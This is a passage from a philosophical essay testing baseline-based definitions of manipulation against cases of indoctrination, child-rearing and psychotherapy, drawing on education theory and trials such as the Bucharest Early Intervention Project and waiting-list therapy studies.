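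The content criterion is related to the truth exemption. Antony Flew (1966) argued in *What Is Indoctrination?* that to indoctrinate is to try to implant a firm belief in doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. This explains why people speak of indoctrination in politics and religion but hardly ever in arithmetic. The usual objection is that a teacher can indoctrinate pupils with truths. For example, pupils taught to recite the theory of evolution and to treat every question about it as disloyal hold a well-supported belief in the wrong way.

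John White's *Indoctrination* (1967) defines indoctrination by the teacher's aim, which is to get pupils to believe something in such a way that nothing will shake the belief. Ivan Snook defended a similar view in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972). By this standard, a failed attempt can still be indoctrination, so the Chinese government's unsuccessful effort to change students' sense of national identity could count as much as its successful effort to change their trust in officials. $D$ would register almost nothing in the unsuccessful case. Critics reply that a sincere teacher can close minds without meaning to. For example, someone who grew up in a sect and now teaches its doctrines as plain facts may not want to make anyone's beliefs unshakeable.

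Others have focused on method. R. F. Atkinson (1965), in *Instruction and Indoctrination*, contrasted teaching that gives pupils adequate support for what they learn with teaching that merely gets them to accept it. This distinction fits the common suspicion of drill, threats and one-sided repetition. The standard objection is that teachers and parents cannot always give reasons that a child understands. Small children have to stop biting each other before they can follow an argument against it, so a strict method criterion would classify all early moral training as indoctrination.

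The outcome criterion concerns the pupil's state of mind after the teaching. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009), in their handbook chapter *Indoctrination*, connect indoctrination with closed-mindedness, an unwillingness or inability to take proper account of reasons for changing one's mind. One objection is that closed-mindedness depends on the pupil as well as the teacher. A stubborn pupil may turn a fair-minded lesson into dogma, and a sceptical one may remain open to argument after years of propaganda.

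Each of these objections has replies, and some philosophers combine several criteria, but none of the four measures how far a pupil has moved from a baseline. To apply them, an assessor has to examine the evidence for what the teacher taught, the teacher's intentions, how the lessons were conducted or how pupils now hold their beliefs. The outcome criterion comes closest to a baseline, since it compares pupils by their final state. But a pupil can become more closed-minded at school without changing a single opinion, or abandon most of what they believed at fourteen and still be ready to reconsider all of it.

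A defender of baselines could try to accommodate this criterion by treating openness as another number in the pupil's profile, alongside those for entertainment and literature. Natural drift would then include a natural level of openness, and an indoctrinating school would depart from it. But so would a school that made its pupils far more open to argument than they would otherwise have been. To condemn only the first school, the defender would have to count only departures towards closed-mindedness. The defender would then be distinguishing the schools by the judgement that open minds are better, and using natural drift only as the point from which to measure departures.

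Neither study lets an assessor apply the outcome criterion, because the Chinese survey and the Riverside questionnaire recorded students' views on officials, markets and meat without testing how they would respond to good evidence on the other side. The studies provide more evidence about method. According to Cantoni and colleagues, China's college entrance examination still gave teachers and students strong reasons to focus on memorising the textbook. At Riverside, the assistants presented arguments for and against eating meat and invited their students to object. After the lesson, more than half of the students still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical.

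## What is the baseline for a child without settled values?

The fourteen-year-old who finds poetry boring already has tastes that a teacher can change, but a newborn wants milk, warmth and company and has no opinion about poetry, honesty or God. Hall (2011) points out in *Origins and Departures*, a doctoral thesis on childhood in liberal thought, that liberal philosophers build their theories around free and self-governing persons, although people become so only after a long process, if they ever do. Baseline criteria have a similar gap, since it is hard to say what a baby valued before its upbringing or would have valued without it.

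Suppose that a list of numbers describes how much a child cares about music, prayer, football and so on. For a newborn every number is 0. The initial-state baseline then has $u_0=0$, and the distance becomes

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_0\right]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}\right].$$

The subtraction has disappeared, so the score measures only how well the child's choices suit the child's present tastes, which designers of recommender systems call engagement. A mother who brings up her son to love the piano therefore gets a worse score if she buys him one than if she never lets him near one.

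The zeros are a simplification, since babies differ in temperament, and some are bolder or easier to soothe than others. But a bold baby may grow up to be a firefighter or a burglar, and an assessor can't tell from its boldness which of the two would depart from the baseline.

Setting the baseline later, say at the age of five, when a child has recognisable likes and loyalties, would build into it whatever the parents have already taught. If a father has taught his son to enjoy kicking dogs by that age, a teacher who rids the boy of this enjoyment departs from the baseline, but the father does not, because he acted before it was set. Asking for the child's approval doesn't help either, because a baby cannot give it and a grown child's approval is itself shaped by the upbringing.

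### Withholding care in Bucharest

The natural-shift baseline seems to avoid this problem because it does not refer to the child's earlier values, but it does depend on what would happen if the parents did nothing. When a company switches off its recommender, its users' tastes still develop in some other way. A baby whose parents do nothing will soon die unless another adult steps in and brings up the child, so in practice the parents' inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ amounts to another carer's policy $\pi'$.

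The closest real case to withheld care is an institution that keeps children alive and gives them little else. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial to compare such institutions with foster care. Its researchers screened 187 children in six Bucharest institutions, excluded 51 for medical reasons, and enrolled the other 136, who were between 6 and 31 months old. Their parents had all abandoned them at or soon after birth. The researchers randomly assigned 68 children to foster families and 68 to the usual care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the project recruited and supported 56 foster families.

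*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 observations of 130 of these children, made at six ages from 30 months to 16–18 years. The differences below are in standard deviations and compare the children assigned to foster care with those assigned to usual care.

| Outcome | Difference with foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
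| IQ | +0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain activity (relative alpha power) | +0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Reactive attachment disorder symptoms | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement symptoms | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression and similar problems | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
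| Attention deficit and hyperactivity symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

Attachment disorders are closer to being values than IQ or height, because they concern whom a child trusts and cares about. A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely turns to a carer for comfort, and one with disinhibited social engagement disorder will go off with a stranger. The largest effect in the table is on reactive attachment disorder.

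The children in usual care may also have developed less concern for other people. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, describes a follow-up at age 12 in which they were 7.2 times more likely than the foster children to score above the cut-off on a questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits. But the groups' scores on the full scale did not differ significantly, so the finding depends on where the cut-off lies. Among boys, the carer's responsiveness to the boy's distress at 42 months partly explained the effect of foster care on these traits, but the carer's warmth did not.

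The trial probably understates the effects of neglect, because the researchers analysed all the children by their original random assignment even though child protection authorities kept finding homes for those in usual care. By age 18, all but 13 of the usual-care children had been placed with a family at some point. However, foster parents may have described their children more favourably than institution staff did, which would exaggerate the foster group's advantage on symptoms but not on IQ.

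Suppose an assessor still took the institution as the neutral reference. At four and a half, the children assigned to institutional care had an average IQ of 73, and the foster children averaged 81. Children from the same city who had always lived with their own parents, whom the project also tested, averaged 109. Measured from the institution, the foster parents had raised their children's IQ by 8 points and the ordinary parents by 36, so the ordinary parents would look like the more drastic manipulators. Some of the 36 points must reflect differences that existed before any upbringing, since the third group was not part of the random assignment and weighed more at birth. But even if the gap were half the size, it would be absurd to treat a neglected child as one with whom nobody has interfered.

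Neglect also influences children. Staff in institutions of this kind got all the children up, fed them and put them to bed at the same time, and this taught the children what to expect of adults. The damage can last. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, a study of the English and Romanian adoptees, cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that the effects of early institutional deprivation persisted into young adulthood, even after the children had grown up in adoptive families.

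Adequate care is the obvious repair, but an assessor who uses it as the baseline has to choose a particular kind of family. Nobody would object to babies being fed and comforted, but the people who do this also bring their own language, customs and values. The foster parents in Bucharest spoke a particular language, went to church or stayed at home, and praised some behaviour and called other behaviour shameful. The assessor has to fill in these details to describe how the child would have been raised.

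### Choosing another family

The counterfactual baseline openly takes this step. For a small child, the natural alternative to name is growing up with other parents.

In a hypothetical custody dispute, a devout mother and a father with no religion each accuse the other of manipulating their young daughter. We can write the girl's values as a pair of numbers, the first for how much she would value prayer and the second for how much she would value a free weekend. She would end up at (0.9, 0.1) if she grew up with her mother and at (0.1, 0.9) if she grew up with her father. If the father's home is the reference, the girl raised by her mother adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to $D$ each time she chooses to pray, (1, 0). If the mother's home is the reference, the girl raised by her father adds the same 0.8 each time she chooses a free weekend, (0, 1). Each parent scores 0 against a household like their own,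 so the test can support either parent's accusation or the other's defence, depending on which household is the reference.

If a judge breaks the tie by using the average family in the country as the baseline, every minority becomes suspect in proportion to how unusual it is. A Quaker couple who raise their son as a pacifist would depart much further from that baseline in a militaristic country than in a peaceful one, even if they said and did the same things in both. Parents in a slaveholding county who taught their children that slavery was wrong would have scored much worse than their neighbours. Placing the child with a randomly chosen family, by analogy with the random recommender, has the same problem, because the likely picks depend on who lives there.

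Using the neighbours as the baseline also produces false negatives. Suppose every family in an isolated village belongs to a sect that teaches that God punishes doubt. One couple beat their daughter whenever she asks a question about the faith, and tell her that her dead grandmother can hear her thoughts. By eighteen she shares all their beliefs. The family next door would have raised her with the same methods and the same result, so her parents' departure from the baseline is 0 and what they did doesn't count as manipulation under the test.

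Another couple in the village might have answered their daughter's questions as honestly as they could and let her read what she liked. She might still have come to the same faith and kept it just as firmly for the rest of her life, because she found it convincing or because everyone she loved shared it. Both upbringings score 0 when measured against the neighbours, and both get the same large score when measured against a secular family in the nearest city. Changing the reference therefore can't change the verdict on one couple without changing it on the other.

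### A year with a mentor

The argument so far assumes that the adults in a child's life form the child's values. Children tend to resemble their parents for many reasons, including genes, so resemblance is poor evidence for this assumption. A randomised trial in Germany gave better evidence by adding one adult to a child's life.

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with children aged seven to nine in Bonn and Cologne. In 2011, the researchers wrote to families, concentrating on households that had a low income, a single parent, or no parent with a school certificate that qualifies for university. Of the 590 eligible families who agreed to take part, they randomly assigned 212 to a mentoring programme called Balu und Du and the other 378 to a control group. The mentors were volunteers, mainly university students, who typically spent an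 afternoon a week with the child, cooking, going to the zoo, making things or just talking. Pairs who met did so 22.8 times on average, over about nine months.

The researchers combined three measures of prosociality, a disposition to help and trust others. Each child played games in which they divided stars between themselves and an unknown child, and could exchange their stars for toys. The children also rated how much they agreed with statements such as that one can rely on people one does not know well. Each child's mother rated how considerate and helpful the child was. The interviewers did not know which children had mentors.

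After the programme, the children in the mentoring group scored 0.273 standard deviations higher than the controls. The gap between the controls and children from better-off homes was 0.226, so the programme had in effect closed it. Two years later the mentoring group was still 0.217 ahead. These figures include the 26% of children selected for mentoring who never got a mentor, so the effect of having one was presumably larger. The evidence is weaker for everyday behaviour than for the games, because the mothers' ratings alone showed no statistically reliable difference.

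The same programme seems to have affected honesty. About four years after it ended, Abeler, Falk and Kosse asked 142 of the children selected for mentoring and 252 of the controls to guess in their heads what number a die would show, roll it in private, and report whether they had guessed right (*Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, 2021). Those who reported a correct guess got €2.50. Nobody could check an individual answer, but only one child in six should have been right by luck. From the excess, and assuming that no child who guessed right denied it, the researchers estimated that 58% of the controls and 44% of the children selected for mentoring lied.

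Few people would call the mentors manipulators, but a natural-shift test with a strict cut-off would classify them that way, because the control group provides a good estimate of how the children would have developed without them.

The trial also shows how the baseline can change the verdict on identical conduct. Kosse and colleagues found that the programme had a larger effect on children whose mothers were less prosocial. By their estimates, a child gained 0.307 standard deviations if the mother's prosociality was average, 0.497 if it was one standard deviation below average, and 0.117 if it was one above. A mentor who behaved identically with the last two children would thus depart about four times as far from the baseline with the child of the less prosocial mother. This difference comes from the mothers, but it would affect the result of a test meant to judge the mentor.

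In a later version of the paper, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 40% of the effect came from contact with a highly prosocial adult the child was close to, and another 20% from more intense social interaction. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect because the draw assigned mentors to children but didn't assign these two factors separately. It is still plausible, since a seven-year-old is more likely to copy a mentor who shares a cake than to follow an argument for sharing. A less scrupulous mentor could have produced the same generosity by threatening to stop coming whenever the child kept too many stars.

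### Reaching reason through habit

If small children pick up values by imitation and routine, adults may seem to bypass their reason and so manipulate them. R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, discussed this problem in *Reason and Habit* (1974). Parents and teachers want children to grow into people who act on principles they understand and can revise, but children can't yet understand such principles in the years when upbringing affects them most. Peters wrote that they must therefore "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition." Adults have to begin with rules, example, praise and blame, even though these seem like the wrong way to raise someone who thinks independently.

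Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, considers the paradox of moral education a dilemma for followers of Aristotle, not a logical paradox. Aristotle thought that people come to be guided by reason through habituation, but he did not explain in detail how habit leads to autonomy.

Peters's own solution depends on distinguishing the form of morality from its content. Cuypers (2014) describes the form as higher-order principles for reasoning about what to do (impartiality, the consideration of interests, freedom and respect for persons) and the content as the more concrete code of a particular culture. A child can learn the code by habit, as long as the habits leave room for the principles to take hold later and for the grown child to use them to examine the code. On this view, parents in Lagos and parents in Oslo can teach quite different manners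 and duties without manipulating their children.

Peters improves on a baseline by looking at how a child holds a rule rather than how far the rule differs from someone else's. But the form is not neutral between upbringings. A father who ranks obedience above freedom will reject the claim that freedom belongs to reason and obedience only to a local code. Peters needs an argument for the value of freedom to show that the father is wrong, and comparing children cannot provide one.

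In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani argues that the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding of Aristotle, and that forming habits need not conflict with developing the intelligence that virtue requires. In her account, habit helps virtuous people see the world correctly. For instance, a mother who keeps drawing her three-year-old son's attention to his sister's tears is training him to notice a reason to act differently, and at that age he may be unable to learn about that reason any other way.

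If Vigani is right that a good habit is an early stage of reasoning, people who define manipulation as bypassing reason have less cause to worry about early upbringing. But a parent can train a child's perception badly by the same means. A boy whose father laughs whenever someone cries may learn to see tears only as a sign of weakness, while another boy may learn to see them as a reason for kindness. To tell the good habit from the bad one, we have to judge whether tears are a reason for kindness. Most people will find that judgement easy, but neither boy had an earlier view of tears to compare with his new one.

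### An open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to protect the adult whom the child will become. He argued that some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, belong to adults because only adults can exercise them. Other people must hold these choices in trust until the child is old enough, but they can also violate the rights in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) quotes his example of someone who cuts off a child's legs and so violates the child's right to walk in the future. The same paper quotes his view that an impartial court would send the child into adult life "with as many opportunities as possible."

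Feinberg saw that the adult whose choices he wanted to protect does not yet exist. A grown woman's fulfilment depends on her values, which depend partly on how her parents raised her. If her parents try to respect those future values, their reasoning seems circular, because whatever they do will help determine what the values are. The idea that an adult has determined her own life raises a similar problem, since the self that determined it existed only because others had formed it.

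He answered that self-creation happens by degrees. A two-year-old already has inclinations and a temperament, which influence how she responds to what her parents offer. Her responses help shape who she is at three, when she has slightly more say in what happens next, and her say grows until, as an adult, she is largely in charge. Parents respect the future adult by letting the child take part in this process and by working with her natural inclinations. For example, if a girl spends every free hour drawing, they buy her paper and don't insist on violin lessons.

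This account explains how people can partly make themselves without having chosen from nothing, but it is less helpful as a source of a baseline. Most children have more than one inclination, and a boy may be both musical and quarrelsome. His parents will rightly encourage the music and discourage the quarrelling, but they can't base that choice on his temperament alone, because it includes both. Parents are also sometimes right to work against a child's inclination, as when they help a timid daughter speak to strangers. If natural inclination were the baseline, that help would count as a departure from it.

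Millum objects more broadly in *No right to an open future*, finding no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind, whether to be left alone or to be given something. He argues that the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights are enough to support any justified claims made in its name. Cutting off a child's legs is wrong because children need their legs, and a theory of future autonomy adds little. Feinberg's defenders can reply that some harms are hard to describe without mentioning the later adult. A girl whose parents never teach her to read, in a village where nobody reads, may miss nothing at ten. But if Millum is right, anyone who judges an upbringing has to ask what is good for the child, which is the question baselines were meant to avoid.

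### Authentic values that nobody chose

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers take a different approach to the child's lack of a prior self in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008). Philosophers often call a value authentic if it fits with the values a person already has, or if the person would approve of how they acquired it. Neither condition makes sense for a child's first values. Haji and Cuypers conclude that these values can be authentic or inauthentic only in relation to some later state that the upbringing is supposed to make possible.

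Haji and Cuypers choose moral responsibility as this later state. Before people can be praised or blamed for what they do, they need an "evaluative scheme", which includes standards for judging reasons, some long-term goals, principles for deliberating and the motivation to act on the results. An upbringing is authentic if it gives the child these elements, and if neither the values it instils nor the way it instils them will prevent the grown child from being responsible for their actions. Suppose a mother terrifies her son so thoroughly that as an adult he cannot consider disobeying her. Her method fails the test because he lacks control over much of what he does. A mother who teaches her son to keep promises passes, even though he never agreed to be taught this.

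The proposal looks forward, so the child's lack of an earlier self is no longer a problem. It also sorts the two village families correctly if the beaten daughter grows up unable to question her faith. But responsibility is a fairly low standard. The beaten daughter may run a business, keep her word and understand why people blame her when she breaks it. She may even be able to weigh reasons on every subject except her faith. Most people would hold her responsible for nearly everything she does and still think her parents wronged her. Haji and Cuypers could require responsibility for beliefs as well as actions, but they would then have to say how open-minded a believer must be, a question that philosophers writing about indoctrination have argued over for decades.

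### Whether parents may pass on a creed

The case of the village families raises the question of whether parents who use no threats or lies may bring up a child as a member of their religion. Liberal philosophers disagree sharply about this.

Parents' power over children needs some defence. *Special Agents* argues that if one adult could command another and use force to secure obedience, we would call the relationship a form of paternalistic oppression. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton develops a related comparison between parents and governments. Many liberals think that a government may not use its power to promote one religion. They reason that citizens did not choose to live under it, it can force them to comply, and its decisions affect their whole lives, so it should justify its conduct by values that people of different faiths can share. Clayton argues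 that parental power has the same features, so parents should accept the same restriction and not enrol a child in a comprehensive doctrine, meaning a general view of what makes life worth living.

The restriction also applies to an atheist couple who enrol their son in their own outlook. Parents may tell children about religions, and may teach them to be just and considerate, because those requirements do not depend on a particular creed. Clayton does not accept that being able to leave later makes enrolment harmless. If a church enrolled a sleeping adult as a member, the adult could resign on waking but would still have a complaint.

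Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Family Values* (2014), defend more freedom for parents but deny that they have any basic right to form a child in their own image. They start from a child's need for a close and loving relationship with an adult who has authority over it. That closeness requires parents to be reasonably spontaneous. If a father censored every remark that revealed what he cared about most, his daughter would find it hard to know him and would lose something valuable. He may therefore take her to church and share his faith with her, as long as he also makes sure she becomes able to think for herself and reject it. But he may not go further than the relationship requires just because he wants her to be Catholic.

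Clayton's comparison of parents with the state is the weakest part of his argument. A government can leave religion alone because its citizens already have convictions and can run their own churches. This is harder for the parents of a four-year-old. If they go to Mass, she goes with them, stays with a sitter or keeps one of them at home, and each arrangement teaches her something about what matters in that family. Clayton can answer that he objects only to enrolment, not to every influence, so parents may practise their religion openly as long as they don't aim to make their daughter a member. That answer is consistent, but enrolment is hard to distinguish from other influences in a household that prays before every meal.

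Clayton's supporters can object to Brighouse and Swift that parents and children become close by cooking or watching football together, so closeness doesn't require sharing a creed. Affectionate families also pass on ugly attitudes as easily as good ones. A grandfather's contempt for the people across the river may come out at dinner as spontaneously as his love of hymns. Brighouse and Swift would not allow him to pass on that contempt, because they also require parents to give the child a sense of justice and the capacity for autonomy. But then those requirements set most of the limits on what parents may do, and closeness settles only what they may do within them.

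Brighouse and Swift's view seems easier to live by in everyday cases, since it does not ask parents to hide what they believe. But on either view, how far the daughter's values moved does not settle the dispute. Clayton asks whether her parents can justify their authority to someone who might not share their faith, while Brighouse and Swift ask what the relationship needed and whether she can still make up her own mind. If two daughters are equally devout at eighteen, then on either view one upbringing can be acceptable and the other wrong.

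### Counting a child's options

Feinberg's phrase about opportunities suggests another baseline, which would measure options instead of values. Let $O(\pi)$ be the set of lives a grown child could realistically take up after upbringing $\pi$. The test would flag $\pi$ if it left the child with fewer options than some reference upbringing $\pi'$ ($|O(\pi)|<|O(\pi')|$). This test does not need a prior self, and it might catch parents who lock a child into a sect. It also seems to spare the assessor from judging which available life is best.

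Every upbringing closes some options. To become an elite gymnast, a girl has to start training very young, and she can't spend those hours learning the violin. Claudia Mills (2003) argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* that parents cannot avoid this by offering a little of everything. A child who tries ten activities for a term each keeps all ten options open, but may miss the deep commitment that comes from growing up with one of them.

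Counting options is straightforward when one set contains the other. A child who can do everything her cousin can do and also read has more options however we count. *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) shows that different upbringings often lead to sets of options where neither contains the other. Modern majority culture offers young adults many more options than a traditional religious community does. But the lives open to someone who grew up among the Amish, a Christian group in North America who farm and avoid much modern technology, are not a subset of those open to everyone else. An outsider can buy a farm at twenty-five, but by then it is too late to grow up in that community, with its dialect and its ties between families.

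When neither set of options contains the other, an assessor has to decide how much each option counts. They must judge whether the chance to become a software engineer outweighs the chance to live as an Amish farmer, and whether becoming a dentist and becoming an orthodontist are two options or one. Counting each job title separately favours large modern economies, whatever the child is like, and giving weight to belonging and continuity favours the Amish, so the result depends on a view about which lives are worth having.

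Good parents also close options on purpose. Most children grow up to be adults who could not bring themselves to torture an animal for fun, and their parents would be appalled if they could. When counting the lives left open to a child, the assessor can exclude cruel ones, but only after judging them to be bad.

A more modest version sets a minimum instead of a maximum. It requires that a grown child can read, earn a living, find out how other people live and leave home without losing all contact with the family. People who disagree about religion could agree on much of this list, and a court could use it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to keep children of fourteen and fifteen out of high school. A court applying this minimum to such a case could compare what the pupils would be able to do at eighteen with and without the extra schooling.

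A baseline defined by a list of open options would still miss much manipulation. Suppose a mother pays for her son's languages, music and university, and encourages him to apply for jobs abroad. She has also lied to him since he was six, saying that her heart is weak and that his last absence nearly killed her. Every option on the list is open to him, but he stays at home. His friend had the same education and also stays, because he likes the town and is fond of his mother, who has told him the truth.

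## Whose preferences should judge psychotherapy?

Unlike a small child, an adult who starts therapy has settled preferences from before the influence began. She usually has a view of those preferences too, since she is paying someone to help her change. If baselines suit any practice that deliberately changes people, they should suit therapy. There is also plenty of evidence. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) combines 1,029 studies of 85,952 patients, and researchers in this field often put some patients on a waiting list to find out what happens without therapy.

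### The waiting list as a baseline

In a waiting-list trial, researchers recruit people with the same problem, such as depression, and draw lots. Half of them start therapy at once, and the other half get it when the trial is over. At the end of the treatment period both groups answer the same questionnaire, and the researchers calculate

$$g=\frac{\bar{y}_{\text{therapy}}-\bar{y}_{\text{waiting}}}{s}.$$

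Each $\bar{y}$ is a group's average score, with higher scores meaning better health, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The waiting group matters because many people recover without help. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials that compared a treatment, a placebo and no treatment. The analysts attributed 35% of the treatment effect in depression, and 34% in phobias, to symptoms varying on their own.

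In the terms of the formal models, the waiting group provides an estimate of what happens under the inaction policy, and $g$ is the average departure from the natural shift. A natural-shift test therefore penalises therapists for succeeding, as it does schools. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports an average effect of 1.25 for phobias, 1.18 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.73 for depression and 0.32 for psychosis. With a cut-off of 0.8, the average treatment for phobias would fail the test, while the average treatment for psychosis, which helps patients much less, would pass.

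These trials measure symptoms, but they bear on a baseline criterion about values because depression changes what people want. A depressed man may lose interest in his friends, work and food, and a successful therapist helps him regain those interests. Under the distance $D$, every evening he then chooses to spend with friends counts against her, because without treatment he would not have wanted to see them.

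A test for manipulation could exempt any change that relieves a symptom, but it would then depend on an official list of symptoms, and such lists change. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so an assessor who applied the exemption in 1970 would have excused any therapist who tried to make gay patients heterosexual.

### How natural is waiting?

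Therapy researchers have also found that waiting lists poorly represent the natural course. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, compared trials that used a waiting list with trials whose control group received usual care, meaning the treatment patients would ordinarily get. They covered 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an effect size of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. The gap remained when they adjusted for other differences between the two sets of trials.

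The control groups seem to explain the difference. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations during the trial and people in usual care by 0.64, whereas Cuijpers and colleagues found few signs that therapy patients improved more in one kind of trial than in the other. Adding each control group's improvement to the effect of therapy measured against that kind of control gives about 1.3 both times (0.37 + 0.95 for waiting lists and 0.64 + 0.63 for usual care). These sums are rough because the figures come from partly different trials and use different standard deviations. Still, therapists who changed their patients by similar amounts would seem to look about 50% more manipulative if the assessor compared them with a waiting list instead of usual care. The pattern extends beyond depression. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues,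 2025) found large effects, above 0.94, in waiting-list trials and mostly smaller ones in trials with usual care.

Usual care includes treatment, so people would be expected to improve more with it, but waiting may also hold people back. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent 185 problem drinkers in Toronto the same personal feedback about their drinking. They told half that this was the treatment, and the rest that they were on a waiting list, would get the treatment in four weeks, and were being sent some information in the meantime. After four weeks, 27.6% of the first group who replied were drinking within Canada's safe limits, compared with 13.6% of the second.

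The researchers had not planned this outcome in advance, and the three outcomes they had planned showed no overall difference. However, among people who had already begun to do something about their drinking, those who thought they were waiting reported about six more drinks a week than those who thought they were in treatment. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that being told to wait interrupted their efforts. If so, the researchers influenced the control group too, through one sentence in a letter. People who know nothing about the trial might come closer to the natural course, but they would differ from people who have just asked for help.

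### Changes in personality

Therapy also appears to change traits that people tend to regard as part of who they are. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) covered 207 studies that measured personality during treatment, mostly for clinical problems. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits shifted by about 0.37 standard deviations. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. People with anxiety disorders changed most, and people in treatment for substance use changed least. The kind of therapy made little difference.

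In his own account of the work, Roberts adds that most of the change came in the first month and that it lasted well over a year after therapy ended. The main doubt, he explains, is that depressed people may describe themselves as nervous and withdrawn, then describe themselves differently once the depression lifts, even if their personality hasn't changed. Few studies tracked both mood and trait closely enough to separate them. Roberts and his colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as changes in volunteers who weren't already in distress, and tentatively concluded that the traits had changed. The studies were also small, with 91 participants on average. Roberts estimates that researchers would need about 400 to detect a plausible difference between two kinds of therapy.

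*Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* mentions another meta-analysis that found personality very stable in clinical samples. The two findings are compatible because that analysis measured whether patients kept their rank relative to one another. If every patient in a clinic becomes somewhat calmer, the average changes, but the most anxious patient is still the most anxious. The average matters more than rank for a baseline criterion, because each patient has changed from his or her own starting point.

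Newer research makes the size of the effect less certain. *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, a preprint, describes an eight-week experiment that compared an online training course, a placebo activity and a waiting list among 3,434 adults. People in the training group chose a strength of character to work on. Compared with the waiting list, the training and placebo groups reported similar gains in the chosen strength, extraversion and agreeableness, and a fall in neuroticism. People who knew the participants saw no difference between any of the groups in how much those strengths had changed. Some of the change may therefore come from doing any structured exercise, or exist only in how people describe themselves. A recent review, *Volitional Personality Development*, lists trials with active control groups and ratings by other people among the priorities for the field.

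Roberts gathered from conversations with clinicians that few therapists set out to change anyone's personality, which matters even if the changes are smaller than he estimates. Clients presumably seldom ask for such changes either. A woman who comes for help with panic attacks may leave more outgoing than she has ever been, though neither she nor her therapist planned it.

### Asking for change

Prior endorsement seems the obvious standard for psychotherapy, because a therapist, unlike a meddling stranger, acts at the client's request. If a man asks for help with his fear of dogs and loses the fear, he approved of the change beforehand, so the test correctly classifies the therapy as not manipulative. The natural-shift test misclassifies it because the change is large.

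However, the man may withdraw his approval halfway through. Exposure therapy, the standard treatment for phobias, brings people gradually closer to what they fear. In the fourth session, the man stands two metres from a dog and begs to go home. If only prior endorsement counts, the therapist may keep him there, since he asked for this in the first session and is now speaking out of the fear he wanted to lose. Good therapists treat his original request as a reason to encourage him to stay a little longer, but they let him go if he insists.

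The original request may also come from the illness. Severely depressed people often believe that nothing will help them and that they don't deserve help. If they refuse therapy on those grounds, that refusal is their prior verdict on it. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with anorexia in the early 2000s and found that most could understand the facts about their treatment and reason about them well. Some nevertheless said the risk of death mattered less to them than staying thin. If prior endorsement is the test, a therapist who gets such a patient to care about food, friends and staying alive has manipulated her.

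Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary therapy chatbot whose designers train it on the present preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to doubt them without the chatbot. Asking him once he is well would rely on his later endorsement instead.

### Values that nobody discussed

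Even a clear-headed client can approve only what she knows about. In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), David Rosenthal tested twelve patients' views on sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapists' views, and those who did not improve tended to move away. Twelve patients are too few to establish much, but later researchers often found some version of the same pattern. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an American professional body, cites Kelly and Strupp's 1992 finding that some clients may adopt values similar to their therapist's during treatment. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a review of the field, associates good outcomes with client and therapist values that are similar but not identical.

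Part of the apparent link between agreement and recovery may come from how therapists rate outcomes. Kelly and Strupp also found that therapists' values affect how they perceive clients and outcomes. A therapist who values independence may see a client who has moved out of her parents' house as healthier than one who has decided to stay, regardless of how either client feels. If the same therapist then rates outcomes for a study, agreement with the therapist will appear to predict improvement.

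The convergence is real, and it worries therapists. *The Ethics of Value Conversion in Psychotherapy* (Alan Tjeltveit, 1986) prefers the word "conversion" because it is mainly the client's values that change. Some of this change seems harmless. A client who was afraid to disagree with anyone may learn from her therapist that honesty is worth some conflict, try being honest at work and find that she likes it. Another client may pick up her therapist's contempt for marriage, because he looks bored whenever she mentions her husband and leans forward when she complains about him. Both women asked for help with anxiety, and neither agreed to take on her therapist's outlook, so prior endorsement does not distinguish the two cases.

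Therapists could warn clients at the start that this may happen, and many ethicists recommend telling them about any values likely to affect the treatment. A client who dislikes the therapist's politics or religion could then go elsewhere. But a therapist cannot list every value she might pass on, and she may not know that she is conveying some of them, for example by looking bored when clients talk about their husbands.

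### Steering what clients say

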